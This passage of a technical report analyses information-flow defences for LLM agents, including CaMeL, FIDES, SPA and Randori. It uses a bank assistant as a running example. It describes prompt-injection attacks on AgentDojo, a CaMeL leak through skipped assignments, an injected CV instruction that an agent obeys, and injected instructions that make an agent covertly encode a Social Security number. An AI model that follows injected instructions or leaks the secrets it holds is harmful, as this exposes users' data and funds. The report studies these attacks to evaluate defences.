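Their formal account assumes that the model is a deterministic function from a conversation and a list of tools to a reply. A datastore *d* holds everything the tools can read or change. Each run follows a path of steps, and *g* is the combined effect of those steps on the datastore. Explicit secrecy requires

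*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂),  for every path that a run from *d*₁ can follow.

Because the same *g* appears on both sides, the condition compares what one path would do to two datastores. It does not test whether a run from *d*₂ would follow that path. Suppose the bank's assistant sends the fixed sentence "Your account is under review" only when *h* = 1. Along that path, *g* writes the same sentence into either datastore, so the program satisfies the condition even though the customer learns *h*. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may learn from it.

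The formal definition also allows some direct copying, because it includes the conversation in the path and so makes the arguments of a tool call constants in *g*. Suppose a tool reads the secret *h* = 1 into the conversation, and the model then sends an e-mail containing "1". Along this path, *g* writes "1" whichever datastore it starts from, so the e-mail satisfies the definition despite revealing the secret. The tracked planning loop can block this e-mail because the text inherits the conversation's secret label, so its label check is stricter here than the property meant to describe it.

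Costa and colleagues state that the tracked loop can enforce explicit secrecy, but do not prove it. The lemma in their appendix shows only that applying *g* to the initial datastore gives the datastore that the run reaches.

We can add sampling by storing a random tape, and the current position on it, in the planner's state. The model is then a deterministic function of the conversation and the next numbers on the tape. The label rules do not depend on which function the model computes, so a proof that covered every deterministic model would also cover every fixed tape. Every path a sampled agent can take would then satisfy explicit secrecy.

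Even if the agent satisfied explicit secrecy, it might not satisfy PNI. The earlier averaging argument applies only when both values of *h* give the same public output on each tape. Suppose the model reads *h* and sends the fixed sentence with probability 0.99 when *h* = 1 and 0.01 when *h* = 0. The chosen path on every tape writes either a constant or nothing, so explicit secrecy holds, but the total variation distance between the two output distributions is 0.98. The policy check may stop the e-mail in practice, but explicit secrecy does not require it to.

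### CaMeL: a leak through a skipped assignment

CaMeL's interpreter runs code written by the privileged model and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy that decides whether a call may go ahead. *SPA* points out that the design's security depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to TIPNI. According to Garby and colleagues, its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues also found a leak in the interpreter, which goes back to an example by Fenton. Adapted to the bank, it reads:

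```
a = True
b = True
if h == 1: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_email("Your account is under review.")
```

CaMeL raises the label of a variable only on the branch that it actually takes:

| | *h* = 0 | *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After line 3 | `a` is True and public | `a` is False and secret |
| After line 4 | `b` is False and public | `b` is True and public |
| Line 5 | Sends nothing | Sends the e-mail |

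When *h* = 1, the interpreter skips the assignment to `b`, so `b` keeps its public label. The condition in line 5 is then public, and the policy allows the e-mail. A rule like the one LLMbda applies to conversations would stop the run at `a = False`, before the program could send anything.

This program is deterministic, so once a model has written it, every run leaks *h*, whatever the temperature. A stranger cannot normally dictate such code, because the privileged model receives no untrusted text. However, the untracked retry loop described earlier does pass it censored error messages.

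### Checking a whole plan before it runs

*SPA* calls its planner once per query, before any tool runs. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step:

- retrieve a stored result
- call a tool
- ask the quarantined model
- show something to the user
- choose between two branches
- repeat steps for each item in a collection

A checker then works out the labels and applies a condition's label to both branches. The CaMeL leak cannot arise in the same way, because a plan cannot reassign a variable and the checker also examines branches that the run will skip. If the plan fails the check, the query ends and the planner cannot revise the plan.

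In this system, a plan is "IFC-safe" if every step satisfies the label policy of its destination. This is a condition on the plan and its labels, and the main text has no theorem linking it to what an observer sees. A proof of PNI for a single query could start with the planner, which receives the same input for both values of *h*, so each plan has the same probability in both cases. The checker's verdict depends on labels, not on the secret values. The proof would then need to show that each accepted plan gives the observer the same distribution of outputs for both values of *h*.

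The redaction rule prevents that last step. If the user may not see an item, *SPA* replaces it with a marker and continues. Suppose a plan displays one sentence when *h* = 1 and two when *h* = 0. The checker redacts all three sentences, but as published, the algorithms still show the user one marker when *h* = 1 and two when *h* = 0, which reveals *h*. Rejecting every display step that depends on a secret condition would close this leak.

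Failures cause a different problem when the agent keeps results from earlier queries. It stores results only after a query succeeds, and later planners receive a description of each stored result. If a stranger's malformed invoice makes Monday's query fail, the list given to Tuesday's planner won't include the invoice, and the planner may write a different plan. The planner never reads the invoice, but its input still depends on the failure the invoice caused. A termination-insensitive guarantee for each query would not cover this dependence.

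Typed-language agents, such as tacit by Odersky and colleagues, run a type checker on model-written code before executing it. Garby and colleagues report that all four task suites have already been ported to tacit from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat environments.

The guarantee from a type check depends on what the types record. If they record only which tools a program may call, a permitted tool can still send a secret. If they carry secrecy labels, the check can establish noninterference for every program it accepts. Suppose the model writes the program without access to *h*, and every accepted program satisfies PNI. Each program then has the same probability for both values of *h*, and averaging over programs gives PNI for the whole agent. The agent can safely return type errors to the model and ask for new code if the errors depend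 only on the program's text and public types. Run-time errors can depend on *h*, so returning them to the model can leak it.

The table compares the systems whose formal accounts are described above. The CaMeL row refers to its implementation.

| System | Representation of the model | What has to match | Flows left out | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-secure | Conditional probabilities of steps | Probability of each sequence of steps | Data inside the steps, secrets, failed steps | The definition applies, but the proof needs repair and an assumption about failures |
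| FIDES | Deterministic function | Public effects of one path on two datastores | The choice of path, and secrets copied through the conversation | Extends to each path, but does not give PNI |
| CaMeL | No formal account | No stated condition | Skipped assignments, retries | No theorem to extend |
| *SPA* | Black box | Labels and the policy of each destination | Redaction markers, failed queries | The check still works, but there is no theorem about outputs |
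| LLMbda | Any distribution over replies | Compatible output subdistributions | Failed runs, endorsed data | Holds |

### Randori on the AgentDojo banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking suite, which simulates a bank account and a small file system. The suite has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks, or 144 combinations. With three repetitions, each model made 48 runs without an attack and 432 with one. Three models together made 1,296 attacked runs. Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on two of the models, with its policy checks on and off:

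| System | Model | Tasks completed without attack | 95% interval | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 56–94% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 55–95% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 43–87% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 38–87% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 31–77% | 0 of 432 |
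| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 43–90% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 49–92% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 11–64% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 11–64% | 0 of 357 |

The intervals for completed tasks are wide because the suite has only 16 tasks. Garby and colleagues first average the three repetitions of each task, which leaves 16 numbers. If *s* is the standard deviation of these numbers, Student's t-distribution gives an interval of

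mean ± 2.13 × *s* / √16.

For CaMeL with its policies on, the interval is 37.5% ± 26.6 percentage points. That implies a standard deviation of 0.5, which is possible only if CaMeL completed six tasks in all three repetitions and the other ten in none. Repeating the tasks therefore added almost no information about how it would do on new ones. Treating the 48 runs as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of about ±14 points.

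Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori is as useful as CaMeL with its policy checks off, within the confidence intervals. But those intervals are wide enough to allow a considerable difference in either direction, so they can't establish that the two are equally useful. The gap is larger when CaMeL's policy checks are on, with Randori at 75% and CaMeL at 37.5% using GPT-5.2. Even there, the intervals overlap between 56% and 64%. Since both systems attempted the same 16 tasks, comparing them task by task would be more informative than comparing two intervals.

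The gap also does not isolate the effect of having a sound interpreter, because Randori implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies and lets its model endorse data. Without endorsement, Randori completed six fewer runs with Qwen3.7-plus and five fewer with MiMo-v2.5.

For security, Garby and colleagues divide the 144 combinations of task and attack into two categories, with 97 and 47 combinations. Their intervals agree with Wilson's formula for proportions, using these counts as the sample sizes. If no attack succeeds in *n* combinations, the lower limit for the share of attacks that the agent resists is

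*n* / (*n* + 3.84).

This gives 96.2% for the larger category and 92.4% for the smaller one, so even a perfect score in the smaller category is consistent with an attack success rate of up to 7.6%. The formula assumes that the combinations are an independent random sample, but AgentDojo reuses the same tasks and attacks across combinations, and a real attacker would look for whatever works best.

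Both successful attacks occurred with GPT-5.2 and belong to the smaller category. They don't necessarily contradict the theorem, because Randori lets the model put `endorse` commands in its plan. Randori's file tool marks everything it reads as untrusted, and its payment tool rejects untrusted arguments, so text from a file can reach a payment's arguments only through an `endorse` command.

The earlier case of a customer who asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file is still a problem. If an attacker has changed the account number in the file and the plan endorses that number, the assistant pays the attacker and no check fails. Planning before reading any outside data prevents the file from adding an `endorse` command, but does not make the endorsed value correct.

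No attacks succeeded when Randori ran without endorsement, but Garby and colleagues report results for that version only on Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. No attacks succeeded on those two models with endorsement either, so the results do not show whether removing it would have stopped the two successful attacks on GPT-5.2.

### What attack scores can test

A system can resist every attack in a benchmark and still be unsound. CaMeL with its policies on resisted the attack in all 588 scored runs, even though its interpreter leaks information through skipped assignments. A benchmark can detect that leak only if one of its attacks causes the model to write code that uses it.

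The scores are also weak evidence for the label checks, because few attacks succeeded without them. With its policies off, CaMeL had 5 successful attacks in 622 runs. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that stores untrusted tool results in variables it cannot open. After they corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand, they counted no successful attacks against this planner, even without policy checks. In *SPA*, 0.4% of 949 attacks succeeded with flow checks off. Much of the protection in these tests seems to come from keeping untrusted text away from the planner, which all of these designs do.

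The choice of labels can also make a test easier. AgentDojo does not supply labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. With these labels and its policies on, FIDES had no successful attacks after manual review, compared with 152 for an ordinary planner without checks. This result shows that the checks work when the labels cover every route the attacker uses, but not whether a developer who had not seen the attacks would have chosen the same labels.

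Small counts of successful attacks also need checking by hand. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none had really succeeded. *SPA* reports an attack success rate of 0.2% in tests over several queries with flow checks on. That figure includes two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though the checker had rejected the plan.

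Benchmarks are more informative about usefulness. A noninterference theorem does not address it, since an agent that refuses every request satisfies PNI. Flow checks reduced the share of tasks that *SPA* completed from 53% to 29%, mainly by rejecting plans that used outside data in sensitive actions. In the banking suite, policy checks reduced FIDES's score from 65% to 52.5%. These figures give the bank an idea of how often customers' requests would fail.

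AgentDojo also scores each run separately, by whether the attacker achieved their goal. It does not compare the replies a customer would get for *h* = 0 and *h* = 1, so the scores are not evidence for or against PNI. A single successful attack can still expose a fault in a proved system's configuration or implementation. If a stranger's data changed a trusted action in a Randori run with no endorsement, then a label or a tool's policy would be wrong, or the running system would differ from the one in the proof.

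## Measure leakage when the secret has to enter the prompt

Sometimes the bank has to give the model *h*. An assistant that isn't told about an investigation might say that a transfer will arrive tomorrow when staff have frozen it. If the bank puts *h* in the prompt and tells the model not to mention it, PNI requires every reply to have exactly the same probability under two prompts that differ only in *h*. Ordinary training doesn't make a network's scores agree that precisely, so the bank has to measure how far apart the two reply distributions are and decide how much difference it can accept.

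### A model call as a channel

A channel is a table with one row for each secret value and one column for each observable output. Each entry is the probability of that output given that secret, so every row sums to 1. If the customer can notice that a run failed, "no reply" gets its own column. PNI holds exactly when all the rows are equal.

A table of all possible replies would be far too large to write down. The example here records only whether the reply opens with "Certainly":

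| | "Certainly" | Any other opening |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *h* = 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

As with the informed assistant's table, comparing exact wordings could increase the measured leak but not reduce it. The table also covers only one customer message, one model and one sampling setting. Since the customer chooses the message, the bank needs the figures for the message that causes the largest leak.

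To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose half of all customers are under investigation. By Bayes' rule, a customer who knows the table can infer the following:

| Opening | How often it occurs | Chance that *h* = 1 | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 55% | 63.6% | 0.946 bits |
| Any other | 45% | 33.3% | 0.918 bits |

The last column gives the Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, of the customer's belief about *h*. It was 1 bit before the reply.

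### Five measures for one reply

The common measures answer different questions about this channel:

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | How much can the probability of any event differ between the two values of *h*? | (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3 |
| Guessing chance | How often does a customer guess *h* correctly in one try? | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65, up from 0.5 |
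| Min-entropy leakage | By what factor does that chance rise, on a base-2 logarithmic scale? | log₂(0.65 / 0.5) = 0.38 bits |
| Mutual information | How much uncertainty does a reply remove on average? | 1 − (0.55 × 0.946 + 0.45 × 0.918) = 0.067 bits |
| ε | How far can any single reply shift the odds on *h*? | ln(0.6 / 0.3) = ln 2, or a factor of 2 |

The customer's best strategy is to guess *h* = 1 after "Certainly" and *h* = 0 otherwise. If *h* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, this guess is right with probability (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the total variation distance.

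The two results are not comparable, even though both are in bits. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between two chances of guessing the secret, while mutual information is the difference between two average uncertainties about it. If a bank set a limit of "at most 0.1 bits" without naming the measure, the same assistant could pass under one measure and fail under the other.

The bound ε is the smallest number for which

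P(*o* | *h*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*o* | *h′*),  for every output *o* and both orders of the two secret values.

"Certainly" is only 1.75 times as likely when *h* = 1 as when *h* = 0, but its absence gives a larger ratio because it is twice as likely when *h* = 0. The bound holds whatever the customer believed beforehand. If only 1% of customers are under investigation, seeing "Certainly" raises a customer's estimated chance of being one of them from 1% to about 1.7%. A known ε also limits the distance to (*e*^ε − 1)/(*e*^ε + 1), which is 1/3 here. The temperature of a softmax sampler can provide such a bound.

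### How an average can hide a rare disclosure

Suppose two assistants each hold a random 32-bit account number. One always publishes the last four bits of the number. The other publishes the whole number in one run out of eight and a fixed sentence in the other seven.

| | Always four bits | Whole number in 1/8 of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 4 bits | 32 / 8 = 4 bits |
| Chance of guessing the number afterwards | 4 in a billion | 12.5% |
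| Min-entropy leakage | 4 bits | 29 bits |

By mutual information, the assistants leak equally, although the second reveals every eighth customer's account number. *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy* (Smith, 2011) bases its case for min-entropy on this kind of weakness, arguing that Shannon entropy and mutual information do not give very satisfactory security guarantees. The lecture slides *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) likewise point out that Shannon entropy is a weighted average, while an analyst may care more about the worst case.

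Min-entropy leakage still averages over outputs. Suppose an assistant writes "Your account is under review" with probability one in a million when *h* = 1 and one in a billion when *h* = 0, and otherwise behaves identically. The distance is about 10⁻⁶, the guessing chance rises from 0.5 to 0.5000005, and the mutual information is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ bits. But a customer who receives the sentence can be 99.9% sure of an investigation. Of the five measures, only ε reflects this, at ln 1000, or about 6.9.

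ε does not account for how often an output occurs. It would be the same if the two probabilities were 10⁻³⁰⁰ and 10⁻³⁰³, even though no customer would ever see the sentence. The bank should therefore look at the distance and ε together. A small distance with a large ε means serious disclosures are possible but rare, and the chance that one happens depends on the number of conversations.

### Choosing a measure for the attacker's goal

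Other measures suit attackers who can guess more than once. McIver and colleagues compare four and describe each by the questions an attacker may ask:

- Bayes risk concerns a single guess at the exact value.
- Marginal guesswork is the number of such guesses needed to reach a chosen probability of success.
- Guessing entropy is the average number of guesses needed to find the value.
- Shannon entropy relates to repeated questions of the form "Is the secret in this set?"

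These measures can rank the same two programs in opposite orders. But McIver and colleagues show that their refinement order, which compares the Bayes risk of two programs inside every possible larger program, also respects the other three measures. In this sense, Bayes risk is the most discriminating of the four when the surrounding program is taken into account. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* covers such measures with a single definition of leakage, the average reduction in any continuous, concave uncertainty function. Concavity ensures that observing an output never increases uncertainty on average, although a particular output can.

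A gain function can describe the attacker's goal more exactly. It gives a value *g*(*w*, *x*) to taking action *w* when the secret is *x*. Before the observation, the attacker can expect

*V* = max over *w* of Σₓ P(*x*) *g*(*w*, *x*).

After seeing an output, the attacker repeats the calculation with the updated probabilities, and *V* becomes the average of the results over all outputs. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues compare the two values by ratio or by difference in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. If the gain is 1 for guessing the exact secret and 0 otherwise, *V* is the ordinary chance of guessing the secret, so min-entropy leakage is a special case.

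The bank's example shows why the goal matters. Suppose 1% of customers are under investigation. A customer who wants to guess *h* should then say "no" after either opening, and is right 99% of the time with or without the reply. Min-entropy leakage is zero. But suppose the customer can move money to another bank, which saves €90 if there is an investigation and costs €1 if there isn't. Without a reply, moving the money loses €0.09 on average, so the customer does nothing. With the reply, the customer moves the money only after "Certainly", and the average gain is

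0.01 × 0.7 × €90 − 0.99 × 0.4 × €1 = €0.23 per customer.

The reply has value because it changes what the customer does. The value before the reply was zero, so the ratio is undefined and the difference is the only usable comparison.

Alvim and colleagues give another example that favors measuring leakage as a difference. A database holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a program publishes one user's password. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, while the chance of guessing the password of one user, whom the attacker can choose, rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 10 bits, but the difference is negligible for the whole database and about 0.999 for the single password. Differences can also mislead, since a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems far more serious than a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, although both are rises of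 0.3.

If the bank knows neither the customer's prior beliefs nor their goal, it can use the channel's capacity, the largest leakage over all priors. For min-entropy leakage, this is the logarithm of the sum of each column's largest entry. In the example it is log₂(0.7 + 0.6) = 0.38 bits, the same as for evenly divided customers. Alvim and colleagues cite an earlier theorem which implies that the attacker's expected gain rises by a factor of at most 1.3 for every prior and every gain function with values from 0 to 1. They also prove capacity bounds for other secrets that are correlated with *h* but never entered the prompt.

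The bank can sometimes compare two designs without choosing a measure. Channel A never leaks more than channel B, for any prior or gain function of this kind, if and only if processing B's output can reproduce A. For example, ordinary code that replaces the first word of every reply with a fixed greeting cannot increase leakage under any of these measures, but this guarantee fails if the code reads *h*.

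### Why a harmless reply can come from a leaking channel

The reply "Certainly, we are processing your transfer" doesn't mention an investigation, and the assistant may write it for either value of *h*. It still moves the customer's estimate from 50% to 64%, because its probability is 0.7 under one value and 0.4 under the other. A reviewer can't find the leak by reading this one reply, because the leak comes from the difference between those probabilities.

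Holtzman and West (2026) found large leaks of this sort in *Can You Keep a Secret?*. They gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the secret word, but one written with the secret "lighthouse" was about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A reader model then saw two stories and had to choose the one written with a given secret, so chance was 50%. For five of the seven writer models, the reader was right in 64–79% of trials.

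If a reader sees one text from each of two distributions, its success rate can exceed 50% by at most the total variation distance between them. A true rate of 79% would therefore require an average distance of at least 0.29 between the distributions of stories with different secrets. Each model's 420 trials reuse the same stories, so they are not independent and provide weaker evidence than 420 independent trials would. Holtzman and West found the same effect with two other sets of words.

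With GPT-5.4, stronger instructions to hide the word led the writer so far from the secret's themes that the other story looked like a better match, and the reader chose correctly in only 8.8% of trials. An observer who knows this can reverse the reader's answers and be right 91.2% of the time, so a low score for one guesser does not establish that a channel leaks little.

The same caution applies to short jokes, for which the readers performed close to chance. Holtzman and West report no leakage and explain that the models tend to repeat stock jokes. But Claude Opus 4.6 told a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and a joke about a library for the other four. If it always chose this way, the joke would reveal which group the secret belonged to. This would double the chance of guessing the word from 1/15 to 2/15, a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. The sample is too small to establish either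 that pattern or that the distribution of jokes is the same for every secret.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on the specific model under attack. They gave eight commercial models a random number with an instruction never to reveal it, then asked unrelated, harmless questions at temperature 1. All eight models refused direct requests for the number, but the decoders recovered two-digit numbers without error from Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to the harmless questions.

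A random two-digit number has log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of uncertainty. After the best attack, the decoder's remaining uncertainty was 2.06 bits for Opus and 0.54 bits for Gemini. Fairoze and colleagues calculate this figure by averaging log₂(1/*q*) for each digit, where *q* is the probability the decoder gave to the correct digit, and adding the two averages. A decoder's true average on this score can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so, apart from sampling error, the attacks obtained at least 4.6 bits of mutual information for Opus and 6.1 bits for Gemini. These are the best results over 18 question templates, several decoders and different numbers of replies, so they do not describe a typical single reply.

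Fairoze and colleagues also tested facts about a user's health and finances, which is closer to the bank's problem. Using routine replies by Opus, their classifier had an advantage of 0.319, where advantage is the rate at which it reported a fact when the fact was true minus the rate when the fact was false. The total variation distance is therefore at least about 0.32, close to the 0.3 in the "Certainly" example. A judge model that only looked for the facts in the text had an advantage of 0.058.

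They propose that numbers leak through suppression, in which a model told to protect a value systematically avoids it and leaves a visible gap. In one comparison, replacing a one-line confidentiality instruction with a long policy raised the decoder's accuracy per digit on Opus from 5.4% to 64.3%, where chance is 10%. In the story experiment, by contrast, an instruction not to reveal the word reduced leakage for most models but had no effect on Opus. The bank therefore can't assume that a stricter instruction makes *h* safer, and would have to measure the channel again after every change in wording.

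A customer can also try to create a better channel for leaking the secret. Fairoze and colleagues used injected instructions to make a personal agent encode a nine-digit Social Security number in a prearranged feature of its output. On Opus, they recovered the first digit in 97.1% of trials, and in 76.5% of those trials they also recovered the other eight. Direct requests never produced the number.

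### A limit on harmful actions

For integrity, the rows of the channel are the texts an attacker might supply, and the columns are the actions the system might take. If the distance between any two rows is at most δ, then for every harmful action *A* and all texts *e* and *e′*,

P(*A* | *e′*) ≤ P(*A* | *e*) + δ.

Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly releases a held payment in 2% of runs after an ordinary e-mail. With δ = 0.05, no e-mail can raise this rate above 7%. With δ = 0.3, the limit is 32%, which is little protection. A bound of ε = ln 2 would keep the rate to at most 4%, because it allows the rate to double at most. The difference is larger for rare actions. If an action normally happens once in a million runs, an attacker could raise its rate to about 5% under δ = 0.05, but only to two in a million under ε = ln 2.

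The limit has to cover every text the attacker could write. An average distance over last month's e-mails does not help if the attacker can send a different e-mail. Mutual information has the same problem because its value depends on how often each text occurs, which the attacker controls.

Like PNI, these bounds limit only how much a probability changes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) bounds the probability itself. Its monitor combines the error rates of components such as sensitive-data detectors to compute an upper limit on the chance that an action would violate a policy. In one example, a detector estimates a 45% chance that one message is about a protected company and a 25% chance that another is. A rule that checks each estimate against a 50% threshold lets the agent send both messages to an outside service. But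 the chance that at least one is sensitive is 59% if the two are independent, and can reach 70% if they are not.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot influence when these tools fail, which in this report's terms means δ = 0 for each detector's errors. If an attacker's text could change a detector's output distribution by up to δ, the bank would have to add δ to the detector's failure rate before using that rate in the calculation.

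### Dropping the labels of uninfluential inputs

Measuring the whole channel takes many replies for each secret value, so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to judge, during a single run, which parts of a prompt mattered. Under the usual rule, an output inherits the labels of everything in the prompt. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced the output.

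Siddiqui and colleagues built one version of their method for models that receive retrieved documents in their prompt, and another for a *k*-nearest-neighbours language model, which bases its predictions partly on similar stored text. In tests with an agent, their method assigned better labels in more than 85% of cases than a baseline that asked the model to predict the output's label. This result doesn't establish a limit on what an observer can learn from an output whose label the method has dropped.

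The decision to drop a label can depend on the secret. Suppose that when *h* = 0, the bank's file says "no open case" and has no noticeable effect on the reply, so the system drops the file's secret label and sends the reply. When *h* = 1, the file changes the reply, so the label stays and the policy blocks the reply. A customer who receives an answer can infer that *h* = 0. CaMeL's skipped assignments leak in a similar way.

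A version with a guarantee would need to cover both values of *h*, whereas a test during one run covers only the actual value. If removing the file changes the distribution of replies by at most δ when *h* = 0 and when *h* = 1, the two distributions with the file included are at most 2δ apart. Even with a valid bound of 2δ, the bank would have to decide whether that much leakage is small enough for a public label.

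### Geometric Information Flow, step by step

Geometric Information Flow, the method in *GIF*, gives a score instead of a decision to keep or drop a label. It examines one stretch of the prompt, called a span, and one position in the output. The calculation has five steps:

1. **Perturb the embeddings.** The model converts each input token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The method adds a random vector *U* to the span's embeddings, drawn from a normal distribution with a small variance τ in every coordinate. The rest of the prompt stays the same. The target is the mutual information between *U* and the next token *Y*.
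2. **Follow the change through the network.** The Jacobian *J* is a table of derivatives. It gives the effect of each number in the span's embeddings on the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes token scores. A small perturbation *u* shifts the hidden state by about *Ju*, and the last layer's weights *W* turn this into a shift of *WJu* in the scores.
3. **Convert score changes into probability changes.** The Fisher information matrix, *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ, measures how strongly the next-token probabilities *p* respond. With two possible tokens of probability *p* and 1 − *p*, a change *s* in the gap between their scores has weight *p*(1 − *p*)*s*². This is 0.25*s*² at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01*s*² at *p* = 0.99, because a nearly certain prediction barely moves.
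4. **Combine the pieces.** The matrix *M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*FWJ* summarizes the whole route from the span to the output. For small *u*, half of *u*ᵀ*Mu* approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can distinguish the perturbed distribution from the original.
5. **Replace the model with a Gaussian surrogate.** The surrogate channel outputs *AU* + *N*, where *A*ᵀ*A* = *M* and *N* is standard normal noise. It responds to small perturbations much as the model does, but has an exact formula for mutual information.

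That formula is the score:

GIF(τ) = ½ log det(*I* + τ*M*) = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *M*, which give the output's sensitivity in separate directions. The central theorem is

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF(τ) + *o*(τ)  as τ → 0,

where *o*(τ) stands for an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof first compares each perturbed distribution with the original one instead of with their average, which can only increase the estimate. It then uses the approximation from step 4, and finally shows that the result differs from the score only by terms of order τ². It assumes that the error in the Jacobian's linear approximation grows at most with the square of a small perturbation. Lean has checked the mathematics, but the assumption about a particular deployed model remains outside the proof.

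Computing *J* exactly would take thousands of backward passes through a large model. The implementation instead estimates the sum of the eigenvalues by sending a few random vectors through the network and back. In a test on 150 output tokens, the setting that used the least compute ranked the inputs almost as the exact calculation did, with a rank correlation of 0.957. The sizes of the scores were much less accurate, with a relative error of 36% even at the setting that used the most compute.

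In the paper's main example, an agent screens job applications. Its trusted instructions require five years of experience, but an applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The injected text scores 82 bits, compared with 27 for the system prompt and 16 for the remaining context. The scores correctly rank the injected text as the main influence, but they measure responses to small artificial disturbances, so they don't mean that the recommendation revealed 82 bits about the CV.

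The benchmark tests use only the ranking of the scores. For each agent run, they calculate what share of the highest-scoring input tokens belongs to injected or private text. The table shows the chance that this share is higher in a random run with a policy violation than in a random run without one, averaged over six open-weight models. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. RTBAS is an older method based on the network's attention weights.

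| Benchmark | GIF, top 5 tokens | GIF, top 50 | RTBAS, top 5 | RTBAS, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (private data) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The results are clearly better for injections than for private data, but the bank needs the private-data case for *h*. The test also relies on the benchmark's labels for injected and private tokens, which a deployed system would have to supply itself.

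The scores can help choose what a second model should review. When a judge model saw only the one to three highest-ranked spans, it performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as when it read the whole run. With a single span, it used 63–73% fewer tokens on the two injection benchmarks. When a model with 0.6 billion parameters computed the scores for runs by models up to 200 times larger, no detection measure changed by more than 0.9 percentage points. This makes the method practical when a provider hides its model's internals, but the theorem then applies to the small model and gives no bound for the large one.

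### What a local bound leaves out

"Locally sound" means the bound holds for sufficiently small perturbations around one prompt. Changing *h* from 0 to 1 is not a small perturbation, because it replaces one piece of text with another, possibly of a different length. The embeddings of the two texts can be far apart, and the theorem does not cover the model's behaviour between them.

A small model shows how serious the gap can be. Suppose a single number *x* represents the secret, with *x* = 0 for *h* = 0 and *x* = 1 for *h* = 1, and the log-odds of "Certainly" are

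−0.405 + 1.253 × (3*x*² − 2*x*³).

This gives a probability of 0.4 at *x* = 0 and 0.7 at *x* = 1, as in the bank's channel. The slope of the curve is zero at both points, so *M* = 0 and the score is zero for either prompt, whatever τ is. The theorem is still correct, since tiny changes around either point have almost no effect. But replacing one secret value with the other produces a distance of 0.3. The score can also be high when replacing the value has no effect, because a curve can be steep at two points that have the same probability.

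*GIF* describes an agent that rewrote a user's private notes as a public comment without mentioning the user's home address. The address received a score of zero, which *GIF* treats as certifying that nothing flowed from it. However, a different address could still have changed the wording, and the experiments with secret numbers found leaks in replies that never stated the secret. AgentDAM cannot test for such leaks, because it uses annotations and a judge model to check only for protected information that appears in the output.

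The bound's error term, *o*(τ), depends on properties of the network that the method does not compute, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee at any particular τ. The theorem also covers only one output position, with the earlier tokens fixed. A bound for a complete reply would have to average over all possible sequences of earlier tokens, since the secret may affect those too.

For a one-bit secret, the bank can avoid the approximation if it can read the model's token probabilities. It can give the model both prompts, one for each value of *h*, and compare the next-token distributions. For any reply, it can also multiply the token probabilities under each prompt. The ratio of the two products is the exact factor by which that reply changes a customer's odds on *h*.

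## Choose the temperature and the decoding rule

A bank that has to put *h* in the prompt still chooses the temperature and the decoding rule, which determines how the system picks each token from the model's scores. Changing either setting can make the reply distributions for the two values of *h* more or less similar.

### A limit on ε from the temperature

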